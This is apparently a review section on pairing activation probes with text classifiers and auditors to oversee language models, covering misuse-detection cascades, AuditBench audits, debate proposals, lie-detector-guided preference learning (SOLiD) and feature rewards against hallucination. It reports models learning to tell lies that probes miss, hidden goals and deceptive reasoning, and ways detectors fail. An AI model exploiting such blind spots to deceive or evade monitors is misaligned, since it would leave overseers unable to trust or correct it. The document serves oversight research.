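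Developers can combine behavioural and internal signals in at least four ways. They can merge two scores into one, use a low-compute probe to select cases for a more resource-intensive judge, use an internal finding to decide where an overseer should look, or test an internal finding against the model's behaviour.

### Merging two scores

A yes-or-no flag discards how confident a detector was, whereas a joint score uses it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind at Anthropic. It detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the company's models. For an exchange that both detectors have scored, the system computes

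joint score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier is a separate language model that reads the conversation, and both scores are the values before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the joint score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65. The probe's positive score outweighs the classifier's smaller negative one, whereas a rule that flagged an exchange only when both scores were positive would let this one through.

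The researchers tested different pairs of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get round the safeguards. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that none could look better just by refusing more. The probe combined with a small text classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers that took more compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, which is consistent with the probe making different errors. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which makes the pairs look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and small classifier.

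The probe was trained on labels from another text classifier but still made different errors, evidently because its inputs were different. However, a language model also decided which test responses were harmful, so the test would not have counted misses on harms that were invisible in the text. The result therefore shows that the signals are complementary on visible harms, but it may not carry over to lies about a hidden goal.

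A developer could also use a joint score as a training reward, but the model might then learn to evade both detectors.

### Sending selected cases to a costlier judge

A probe needs very little compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In the invented example, it flags 377 of the 10,000 responses. If the judge reads only those, its work falls by more than 96%, and the system reaches the same verdicts as the rule that requires both flags. But the judge never checks the 20 lies the probe missed, and it wrongly clears 32 of the lies the probe flagged.

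Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, reduce the second problem by using two thresholds:

- below the lower threshold, the system accepts the request
- above the upper threshold, it flags the request without asking the judge
- in between, a language model decides

Their probe looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, on several kinds of request:

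| Type of request | Probe's error rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using known tricks to evade safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Short, plain attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |

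An error is a miss on an attack and a false alarm on a harmless request. Each detector is clearly better on some rows, which suggests that the two are complementary. Error rates alone can't prove this because they don't show whether the detectors miss the same attacks. For short attacks, 8.6% would get past both detectors if they miss the same ones, but only 0.7% would if their misses are independent.

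When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash, its overall error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash did better than Flash. Past some point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, so the probe must have been right on some cases where Flash was wrong. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The overall measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a developer with other priorities might choose different thresholds. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

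Cunningham and colleagues combine a cascade with the joint score. In their production system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system's refusal rate was 0.05%. An earlier cascade, in which a small language model did the first screening, had a slightly lower refusal rate of 0.036% but cost about eight times as much to run.

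The new system's savings in computing are much clearer than its gain in protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be due to chance.

If the judge is strong enough, the probe may add nothing except those savings. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They sent the cases with probe scores nearest the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. This worked better than the probe alone even when the language model was the weaker detector, so the two must have made different errors. But it did not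 work better than the best text monitor, a 70-billion-parameter model that had read every case. The stakes of a conversation are usually apparent from its text, which may be why the probe added nothing to a strong text monitor.

The routing rule also depended on test sets in which half the cases were high-stakes. In real traffic, where dangerous cases are rare, the median score would belong to a harmless conversation, so the rule would send the wrong cases to the judge. With a better rule, the same kind of routing can select which training labels an expert should check.

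Parrack and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much white-box access improves a black-box monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite that work as one of the comparisons in which probes do at least as well as text monitors, but they call the overall evidence mixed, partly because white-box tools did not help the auditing agent in AuditBench.

### Telling an overseer where to look

An internal finding can be useful even if it is too vague to count as a verdict. Suppose the model that guards the diamond has unusual activity in its features for one camera while it plans. An overseer could then check that camera for tampering, and might find a trick that an unguided review would miss.

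One AuditBench model criticised proposals to regulate AI but did not object to regulation in general. An auditing agent that could only chat with the model identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. The features narrowed down the questions worth asking, though they did not show what the model would say about a law.

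Black-box tools could provide the same guidance. Text completion and prefilling each led to success in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles in 14. The autoencoder complemented plain chat on this behaviour but would have added little for an auditor who already had the best prompting tools.

An overseer with two sources of evidence may also neglect one of them. In another condition, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Petri is a black-box tool, but the result matters for any kind of hint:

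| Hidden behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds help that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Agents in the two conditions found different things, so the evidence was complementary. But agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often and missed things they would otherwise have found. Their overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. A developer could avoid some of this loss by running the two kinds of audit separately and pooling the results.

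*How to train your model organism* tests a closer pairing. The auditor initially sees interpretability readings beside the model's answers, so that it can learn what they might add. Each later request for readings uses up two turns of the investigation. This is a realistic constraint, since time spent on internal evidence leaves less time for questioning the model.

Developers have started to use interpretability tools in this supporting role. In a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another) as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Another Anthropic system card covers large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts, along with a study of the model's overly aggressive actions.

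### Testing an internal finding against behaviour

Internal signals also produce false leads, and text can expose some of them. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained labelled a question high-stakes when it came from someone who had gone out through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The mistake is obvious to anyone who reads the message. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", the label changed to low-stakes, which showed that the word had caused the error.

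The false confessions that honesty steering produced in AuditBench are harder to spot. An auditor can test such a confession by setting up situations in which the fault should appear and watching the unsteered model. But the agent in AuditBench tended to pursue the false confessions instead of asking more productive questions. Behavioural testing protects an auditor from false leads only if each test takes little effort and the auditor drops a lead that keeps failing.

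Confirmation is more decisive than refutation. If the model does what the internal finding predicted, the auditor has evidence that other people can check. If it does nothing unusual, the finding may be wrong, or the auditor may not have found the trigger. Take the earlier calculation in which a probe's flag raised the chance of a lie about a hidden goal to 69%. Suppose a follow-up test would expose such a goal half of the time and never raises a false alarm. When the test finds nothing, the chance falls to

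(0.69 × 0.5) / (0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31) = 53%

The auditors would still have good reason to worry. Refutation is weakest for models that behave well under almost every test, and those are the models developers most want internal evidence about.

### Overseers that inspect the model they are judging

The idea of giving an overseer evidence about a model's internals is older than most of these tools. Several proposals in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) combine a method for judging difficult outputs with transparency tools, which are meant to show what a network is computing. Hubinger notes that recursive reward modelling, an earlier DeepMind proposal, already included the option of giving feedback on a model's cognition.

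One of the proposals uses amplification. A person answers questions with help from a model, M, and developers train M to imitate the answers the two produce together. The trained model becomes the assistant for the next round, so the person and model together should improve over time. Hubinger adds regular inspections. The person, helped by a version of M, uses transparency tools to examine the model being trained and searches for inputs that make it misbehave. In a variant, developers train M directly to pass the inspection.

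In another proposal, two copies of a model debate in front of a human judge, arguing for different answers. Each can question earlier versions of the other. Each can also inspect the other's internals and win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive reasoning. This gives an opponent with similar abilities a reason to search the network, so the judge doesn't have to do it alone.

Both proposals depend on tools that still work when a model is trying to defeat them. For amplification, Hubinger also requires inspections frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, since a model that is already deceptive might learn to disguise its internals. The overseer starts out at least as capable as the combination that M learns to imitate, but M may become stronger than that combination. Even an overseer stronger than M could miss deception if it is easier to hide than to find. Hubinger suggests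 checking for a simpler property that would rule deception out, such as whether the model chooses its outputs without regard to their later consequences.

Debate requires one debater to defend an answer it may not believe, so a rule against all deception would make it unworkable. The debaters also need to learn to recognise deception in a model's internals, and Hubinger points out that training examples would seem to require deceptive models, which developers are trying to avoid creating. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have flaws, now provide such examples, but nobody knows whether a debater that learned from them would recognise deception that arose on its own.

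No published experiment appears to have run either proposal in full. AuditBench probably comes closest, but nobody trained its auditing agent to use the interpretability tools. The agent also inspects a finished model, whereas Hubinger's overseers would inspect a model repeatedly as it learned. The poor average results of AuditBench's white-box tools are therefore weak evidence about how an overseer trained to use them would perform.

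## Using a lie detector to choose which training labels get expert review

Hubinger's proposals need an overseer who can search a whole network for signs of deception. A much simpler way to bring internal evidence into training is to use a probe to flag suspicious answers. An expert labels the flagged answers, a cheaper labeller handles the rest, and the model learns from both sets of labels.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). They studied it mainly because they expect developers to adopt something like it to save money, whether or not it is wise. Even alerting ordinary labellers to possible lies would count as SOLiD, with the same people acting as both cheap labeller and expert. The savings could be large. Cundy says in a talk (*Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie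 Detectors*) that closely checking a single coding-agent transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

### From a few expert labels to a trained model

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Experts label a small sample of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. Developers run the original model on those responses, record its activations at the middle layer and the last token, and fit a linear probe to the labels.
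3. They run the probe on all the other responses. Any response that scores above a threshold goes to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap labeller.
4. The labellers' scores determine which response in each pair counts as preferred. Developers fine-tune a copy of the model to imitate the preferred responses.
5. They train a reward model on the pairs.
6. They train the fine-tuned copy by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

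The probe has no role after step 3. It affects the final model only through the labels, unlike methods that put a probe's score directly into the reward.

To test the procedure, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 artificial conversations written by commercial language models. Each has a system prompt with several facts, at least one of them sensitive, followed by a user's question and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies any problem and mentions a 12% rise in usage.

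The researchers used 5% of the conversations to train the probe and set its threshold, 5% for the final evaluation, and the remaining 58,500 to train the model. They already knew which reply was the lie, so they simulated both kinds of labeller with a formula instead of using people or language models.

### Why an unflagged lie still pays

The formula gives each response a reward:

- a lie that the probe does not flag: 2
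- a truthful response, flagged or not: 1
- a lie that the probe flags: −1

A cheap labeller is taken in by the unflagged lie and likes it better than the truth. An expert recognises the flagged lie and marks it down. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the rewards into a choice between the two responses:

P(lie preferred) = σ(reward of lie − reward of truth)

This is σ(2 − 1), or 73%, for an unflagged lie and σ(−1 − 1), or 12%, for a flagged one. The 2025 paper gives 5% for the flagged lie, but *Avoiding AI Deception*, a FAR.AI post about the same experiments, says the truth wins 88% of the time, which agrees with the formula.

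At a TPR of 60%, the lie is preferred in 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 73%, or about 36%, of all pairs. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

| Probe's TPR | Pairs in which the lie is preferred | Average reward of a lie | Unflagged lies among 58,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.2 | 23,400 |
| 80% | 24% | −0.4 | 11,700 |
| 90% | 18% | −0.7 | 5,850 |
| 99% | 13% | −0.97 | 585 |

Telling the truth earns 1, so in every row a model that lied indiscriminately would earn less than an honest one. But a model that told only unflagged lies would earn 2 in every row. A higher TPR makes such lies rarer without reducing their reward. As Cundy and Gleave acknowledge, the best possible policy under SOLiD is still deceptive unless the probe catches every lie.

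Whether training produces that policy depends on what the reward model learns. With 23,400 examples of lies that went unflagged, it may learn to score them above the truth. With only 585, it may learn only that lies score badly. The policy trained on it would then be honest, even though the labels contain an incentive to lie.

In SOLiD, the detector's TPR mostly affects how honest the trained model is, and its FPR mostly affects how much the developer pays for expert review. A reader of the FAR.AI post objected that the TPR is a poor measure of a detector, because one that flagged everything would have a TPR of 100%. That is true in general, but in SOLiD such a detector would send every response to an expert, which would produce good labels at enormous cost.

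### What expert review costs

DolusChat is a poor place to test how much expert review a lie detector can avoid, because half of its responses are lies. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 responses and a probe with an 80% TPR and a 1% FPR. Experts would review 48,600 flagged responses, in addition to the 6,000 labelled to train the probe. Together, these make up almost half of the data. Reviewing about as many responses at random would also give lies a lower average reward than truthful responses.

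Where lies are less common, the probe has a clear advantage. Suppose that 10% of the 120,000 responses are lies, and that the developers train a cruder probe on only 300 of them, with an 80% TPR and a 5% FPR. Experts have to read about 3,000 responses to find the 300 lies. They then review

120,000 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 15,000

flagged responses, so the total is 18,000, or 15% of the data. If the experts spread those 18,000 checks at random, they would catch 15% of the lies, and the average lie would earn 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 1 = 1.55, which is more than the truth. (The paper prints 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) With the probe they catch 80% of the lies, and the average lie earns −0.4.

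This comparison assumes that the policy lies without regard to which lies the probe would flag.

### When training produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which lied in about 22% of its answers to DolusChat prompts before this training. They compared two training methods, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. DPO replaces the last two steps of the procedure and needs no reward model. It adjusts the policy to favour the preferred response in each stored pair, and the policy writes no answers during training.

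Three of the trained models show how far the results varied. The third column is calculated from the label formula.

| Method | Probe's TPR | Pairs in which the lie is preferred | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the first row, the model lied almost every time even though most labels favoured the truth. Reinforcement learning trains the model towards whatever scores highest rather than matching the proportions in its training data. With a weak probe, lies that the probe did not flag scored highest.

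GRPO models generally lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector's TPR was below about 70%. DPO models lied in less than 25% of answers at the TPRs a developer could realistically expect, though the FAR.AI post reports rates of up to 65% with much weaker probes. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO scores every answer the policy tries during training, while DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers per prompt. However, DPO usually produces less capable models than GRPO.

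With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the KL penalty cut the GRPO model's deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a probe that caught about 91%, changing the penalty made much less difference. The penalty keeps the policy honest only if the fine-tuned copy it starts from is already fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty, because recent training methods for reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

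An accurate probe, limited exploration and keeping the model close to an honest starting model all favoured honesty. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, along with monitors that play no part in the labelling.

It isn't entirely clear why the change from honest to deceptive models was so abrupt. In one set of runs, the researchers trained a stronger reward model directly on the three rewards instead of the noisier preferences. As the probe's TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of unflagged lies that this reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. The moderate improvement in the reward model seems too small to explain such a jump. Producing an honest policy with the stronger reward model also required a better probe, with a TPR of about 75% instead of 60%. This suggests that larger models, which learn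 more from fewer examples, may need better probes too.

### Results up to 405 billion parameters

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether SOLiD gets worse as models grow. The team, which includes Cundy and Gleave, trained five Llama models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and six Qwen models (0.6 billion to 32 billion). They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty continually during training so every policy ended up about the same distance from its starting point.

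Their main measure is undetected deception, the share of all answers that are lies the probe misses at a fixed, strict threshold. With a 99% TPR during labelling, it fell from 34% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in the one with 405 billion. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier decline. At TPRs of 80% and above, the statistical evidence for the Llama trend was strong even without the largest model, which the team trained only once per setting because of the cost. At lower TPRs, the evidence was marginal.

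Larger models had better probes, as the researchers expected. As they had feared, larger reward models also more strongly preferred undetected lies to honest answers at TPRs up to 80%. Larger models' final policies were still more honest, and a statistical analysis suggests this is because these models started out more honest. How much the fine-tuned copy lied before reinforcement learning predicted the outcome about as well as the reward model's preference did.

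The larger models were more honest even before fine-tuning, when the smallest models gave deceptive answers to about 80% of prompts and the largest to fewer than 20%. Small models often make up facts, and the judge counted this as deception. So part of the decline from 34% to 14% probably comes from large models making up fewer facts, regardless of the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that oversight by internal probes can keep pace with capabilities. Their results show that SOLiD doesn't fail at 405 billion parameters under these conditions, but are weaker evidence that the probe caused the improvement.

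The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o judged which answers were lies, and it agreed with a human annotator on 86% of a sample of 50. Its judgements can reveal a trend across many models, but they aren't accurate enough to establish that the true figure for the largest model is close to 14%.

### A probe trained on someone else's lies

In the basic experiments, commercial models wrote both the responses that trained the probe and those it later classified. A developer would more likely want labels for answers from the model being trained, called on-policy data. Hollinsworth and colleagues produced such data by asking Llama models to answer DolusChat prompts, often adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." A second model checked whether each answer was truthful or deceptive.

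A probe trained on the commercial models' text did badly on these answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses at high TPRs. Training the probe on the model's own answers reduced false positives, and for the 70-billion-parameter model they were about as low as in the basic experiments at TPRs up to 90%.

A more serious problem is that the probe missed most of the lies the models told without being instructed to deceive. At its working threshold, it flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers also compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt. The probe scored instructed lies higher than the truthful answers at least 90% of the time, but it did so for spontaneous lies only 53% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

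Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some hardly seem to be lies. In one case, a logistics assistant had let through explosives disguised as religious artefacts, and its "truthful" and "deceptive" answers both disclosed this in almost the same words. Errors by the judge could therefore account for some of the misses. But almost all the evidence that the probe works comes from lies that models wrote on request, and a developer running SOLiD is worried about spontaneous ones. Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap between prompted and trained lies.

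### Transfer between datasets

A developer may have no labelled lies at all for the task in hand and have to borrow a probe from another one. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other datasets and used them to label DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples in which a system prompt puts pressure on the model to deceive. TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements, such as the claim that the daisy is the largest flower in the world. In a summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give the share of truthful responses that each probe flagged at a 90% TPR:

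| Probe trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | Not reported |

The trained models had about as much undetected deception with a borrowed probe as with the original one. This follows from the test's design, since the researchers compared the probes at equal TPRs and the simulated expert gave every wrongly flagged truthful response its normal reward. But borrowed probes lead to more unnecessary expert reviews. Out of 10,000 truthful responses, experts would review 30 unnecessarily with the DolusChat probe on Llama, and between 4,300 and 6,700 with the MASK probe on Qwen. With that many false flags, the probe might save too little expert time to be worth using.

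The comparison also leaves out the practical difficulty of setting a threshold that catches 90% of lies on a new task, which requires labelled lies from that task. A developer who borrows a probe because they have no such labels can't tell whether its TPR is 90% or 60%. With GRPO, the model was mostly honest at a TPR of 90% but mostly deceptive at 60%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to train the probe on varied data that covers the task. Evidence is mixed on whether variety helps with unfamiliar lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including flattery, deliberate underperformance and false accounts of the model's own reasoning (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). They then trained Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about such transcripts. AUROC rose from 60% to 95% on the kinds of lie used in training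 but reached only 70% to 75% on other kinds, and combining more datasets did not close the gap.

These detectors were whole language models that answered a question, so the failure is not limited to linear probes. However, the FIBS probes did transfer to lies about hidden goals. The SOLiD experiments trained each probe on about 3,000 labelled responses or fewer, and probes trained on a larger and more varied set like FIBS might transfer better.

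### Rejecting flagged responses without review

The cheapest version of the method, SOLiD-Defer, stops using expert review once the probe is trained. It gives every flagged response a reward of −1, whether or not the response is a lie. In the DolusChat example with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this avoids all 48,600 reviews.

The two versions differ only in how they treat truthful responses that the probe wrongly flags. An expert corrects these mistakes in standard SOLiD, but they stay in the labels in SOLiD-Defer. If the probe flags both responses in a pair, each has a reward of −1 and either is equally likely to be preferred. If it flags the truth and misses the lie, the lie is preferred with probability σ(2 − (−1)), or 95%.

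Such pairs are rare with a good probe. If the probe has a 99% true positive rate and a 50% false positive rate, and its errors on the two responses are independent, the lie would be preferred in about 31% of pairs, compared with 13% under expert review.

In their preliminary test, Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest models at TPRs between 80% and 90%. Deception rose again above 90%, as false positives became common, though largely because of a single policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise. In their results, undetected deception settled between roughly 10% and 20% at TPRs of 90% and above, about the same as with expert review. The rate stayed close to that of the standard version even when they used a MASK probe that flagged about half of all truthful responses. They suggest that clearly honest answers may still have received more reward on average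 than ambiguous ones, but they did not test this.

According to the paper's summary, SOLiD-Defer matches the full method only while false positives are rare, which is a more cautious claim than the experiment suggests. Given how noisy the labels become at a 50% FPR, that caution seems sensible until someone repeats the result on other tasks. Nobody measured what else the penalty might teach the model. If a probe tends to flag frank answers about embarrassing facts, a model could learn to avoid the subject, and a measure of undetected lies would not necessarily show it. SOLiD-Defer also turns each of the probe's flags into an unchecked penalty, which brings it closer to using the probe as a reward.

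### How realistic the labellers and the lies are

Real labelling differs from the simulation in several ways. Real labellers usually compare two responses side by side, whereas SOLiD's formula may assign the two halves of a pair to different labellers. Real pairs also often contain two honest answers, one more useful than the other, and most don't consist of one truth and one lie. Cheap labellers are worth paying because they can tell which answer is more useful. DolusChat doesn't measure usefulness, so, as Cundy and Gleave point out, it can't show why a developer would use cheap labellers at all instead of training only on the experts' labels.

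Experts may also be less reliable than this method assumes. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their transcripts with full information about how each one was produced, about a quarter of the labels changed, and the team still found the result difficult to trust. The probe can learn any systematic mistakes in the experts' labels, and the same experts may repeat those mistakes in step 3.

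The 2025 experiments counted a response as deceptive only if the preceding conversation directly contradicted it. This makes labelling easier but leaves out answers that mislead by omission. For the 2026 study, the researchers told the judge to count those as well. On the same 200 answers from a policy trained with a 70% TPR, the judge labelled 57.5% deceptive under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones. The verdicts differed on 33 answers, and a human annotator who could not see either verdict called 28 of them deceptive. The 2025 figures may therefore understate how much some of the trained models misled people.

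Even the broader definition covers only lies that a careful reader could find by checking the answer against the system prompt. For this reason, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting "somewhat contrived" in their summary, and say that a monitor reading the text would outperform the probe there. Neither study used a text monitor in place of the probe. The experiments test how a model responds when a detector with a known error rate influences its labels, and the results might be much the same for a detector that did not use activations.

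The probe is also limited because it always reads the original model's activations, even when another model wrote the response. Its score for a given prompt and response is therefore fixed, so, like a human judge, it can't distinguish two policies that give identical answers. When the original model wrote the response, its activations can add evidence about what it represented at the time, but not about a goal or belief that the policy acquired later in training. To catch a lie about such a goal, developers would have to read the policy's own activations as training changed them.

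## Using internal features as a training reward

In SOLiD, the probe decides only which answers an expert checks. Developers can also train a model directly on measurements of its internals. They can add a probe's score to the loss, use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, or change the model's activations while it learns.

### Three routes into training

If a probe detects something unwanted, fine-tuning can minimise its score along with the ordinary loss:

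total loss = language-modelling loss + λ × probe score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probe is a formula applied to activations, its gradient gives the direction in which to change them. The linear probe from the first section had weights w = (2, −1) and gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 0.88. The gradient of that score is

0.88 × (1 − 0.88) × (2, −1) ≈ (0.21, −0.11)

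so the score falls if the first number goes down and the second goes up. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to produce that shift, even if the text the model writes stays the same.

In reinforcement learning, the probe's score can replace or adjust the reward model's. The algorithm treats the score as a plain number, so no gradient passes through the probe. In SOLiD, for example, the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model that is given the finished answer, so the policy can't raise the score by changing its own activations. If the probe reads the policy's activations instead, a change in them can alter the score, and training will reinforce any change that raises it.

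The remaining method is to alter the model's activations during fine-tuning, without using a score. For example, developers can remove a direction that represents an unwanted concept, so the model has to learn its task without that concept.

### How a model learned to correct its own claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), a method they developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. They used it to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Checking such a statement reliably takes a web search, and 300 steps of their training needed almost ten million judgements. The method has six steps:

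1. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google, wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up on the web twice. It found 65% of the five million claims supported and 23% unsupported. For the rest, it found too little information or its two checks disagreed.
3. The researchers trained two probes on Gemma's activations, one to locate claims in a text and one to estimate whether each claim is false.
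4. Gemma reconsidered the unsupported claims in a separate context. It had to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and write a short continuation to match.
5. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the corrections and retractions, again with web search. The researchers trained two more probes to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for retractions.
6. In reinforcement learning, the policy wrote new answers, and the probes from step 3 flagged claims with an estimated chance of at least 70% of being false. The policy wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read each response, and the matching probe from step 5 scored it.

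Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Retracting was easier, and 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. In one example from after training, an answer gave 2005 as the year the European Commission blocked a Siemens bid for part of Alstom, but the correct year was 2019. The policy added that it wasn't aware of a blocked deal in 2005 and told the reader to check the source.

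A model can make an error even when its activations contain information about that error. Goodfire's companion article, *Features as Rewards*, gives some possible reasons. Models also write fiction, so a model may not reliably detect that a task calls for accurate recall. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers whether or not they were true. The part of the network that checks a fact may also have little influence on the part that states it.

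### How text judgements limit the reward

The probes from step 5 learned only whether a response resolves a false claim. They had no reason to learn whether it is readable or useful, so the researchers multiplied the probe's score by judgements of legibility and relevance. A frozen copy of Gemma makes these judgements from the text. In practice, they work as conditions that a response has to meet:

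- An unreadable, overlong or badly formatted response earns −0.2.
- A response earns 0 if it is too vague, or if it mentions the correction exercise itself.
- A response also earns 0 if it does something other than what it announced, such as retracting a claim it said it would correct.
- Any other response earns a reward based on the probe's score, which the researchers limit to between 0.1 and 0.95.

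Without a further adjustment, the policy might have retracted everything, since that is easier than finding the right answer. The researchers therefore used

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

where λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the valid responses. If λ is 0.1 and the probe gives a retraction 0.9, the reward is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. A specific correction with a probe score of 0.6 earns 0.6, so it pays better than the retraction. If the probe gives the correction only 0.3, the policy does better to admit that it doesn't know.

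Behavioural oversight therefore determines much of this reward. Gemini produces the labels from the text, Gemma's reading of the text restricts which responses can score well, and a KL penalty also applies. Gemini also evaluated the final results, using much the same prompts and tools as for the labels, so the evaluation would miss any systematic mistake that the probes had learned from those labels. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes large errors of this kind less likely.

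### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. It includes the trained policy, the probes that flag doubtful claims, and a final selection step in which the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes help to choose one. The counts in this table are averages calculated from the full results:

| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
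|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with its corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the false claims that it resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part comes from leaving corrections in the context. Once an answer contains a correction, the model makes fewer false claims in the text that follows. It may avoid building on the original mistake or become more careful in general. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

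Much of this benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma had 31% fewer hallucinations with the same probes and its own corrections inserted as it wrote. Training Gemma to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions raised the reduction to 39.4% in a single run. The feature reward accounts for most of the remaining 19 points, because the system still reduced hallucinations by about 57% without choosing among 32 responses.

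The flagging probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the rest never reached the correction stage. Of the claims the probes caught, the policy corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%.

The probes also wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these, whereas the trained policy maintained almost none. It had learned to change whatever the probes flagged, as would be expected when the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim. The 58% figure already includes these wrongly changed claims as errors. However, lowering the flagging threshold to catch more false claims would also make the policy withdraw more true ones.

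About 3% of answers went badly wrong after a correction. In one answer about a US Supreme Court case, the policy invented a raid on a logging business, then correctly replaced it with the case's real subject, the seizure of company records. Later it wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept making claims about it and retracting them. Otherwise the side effects seem small. Scores on standard tests barely changed, and Gemini preferred the trained policy's uninterrupted answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time.

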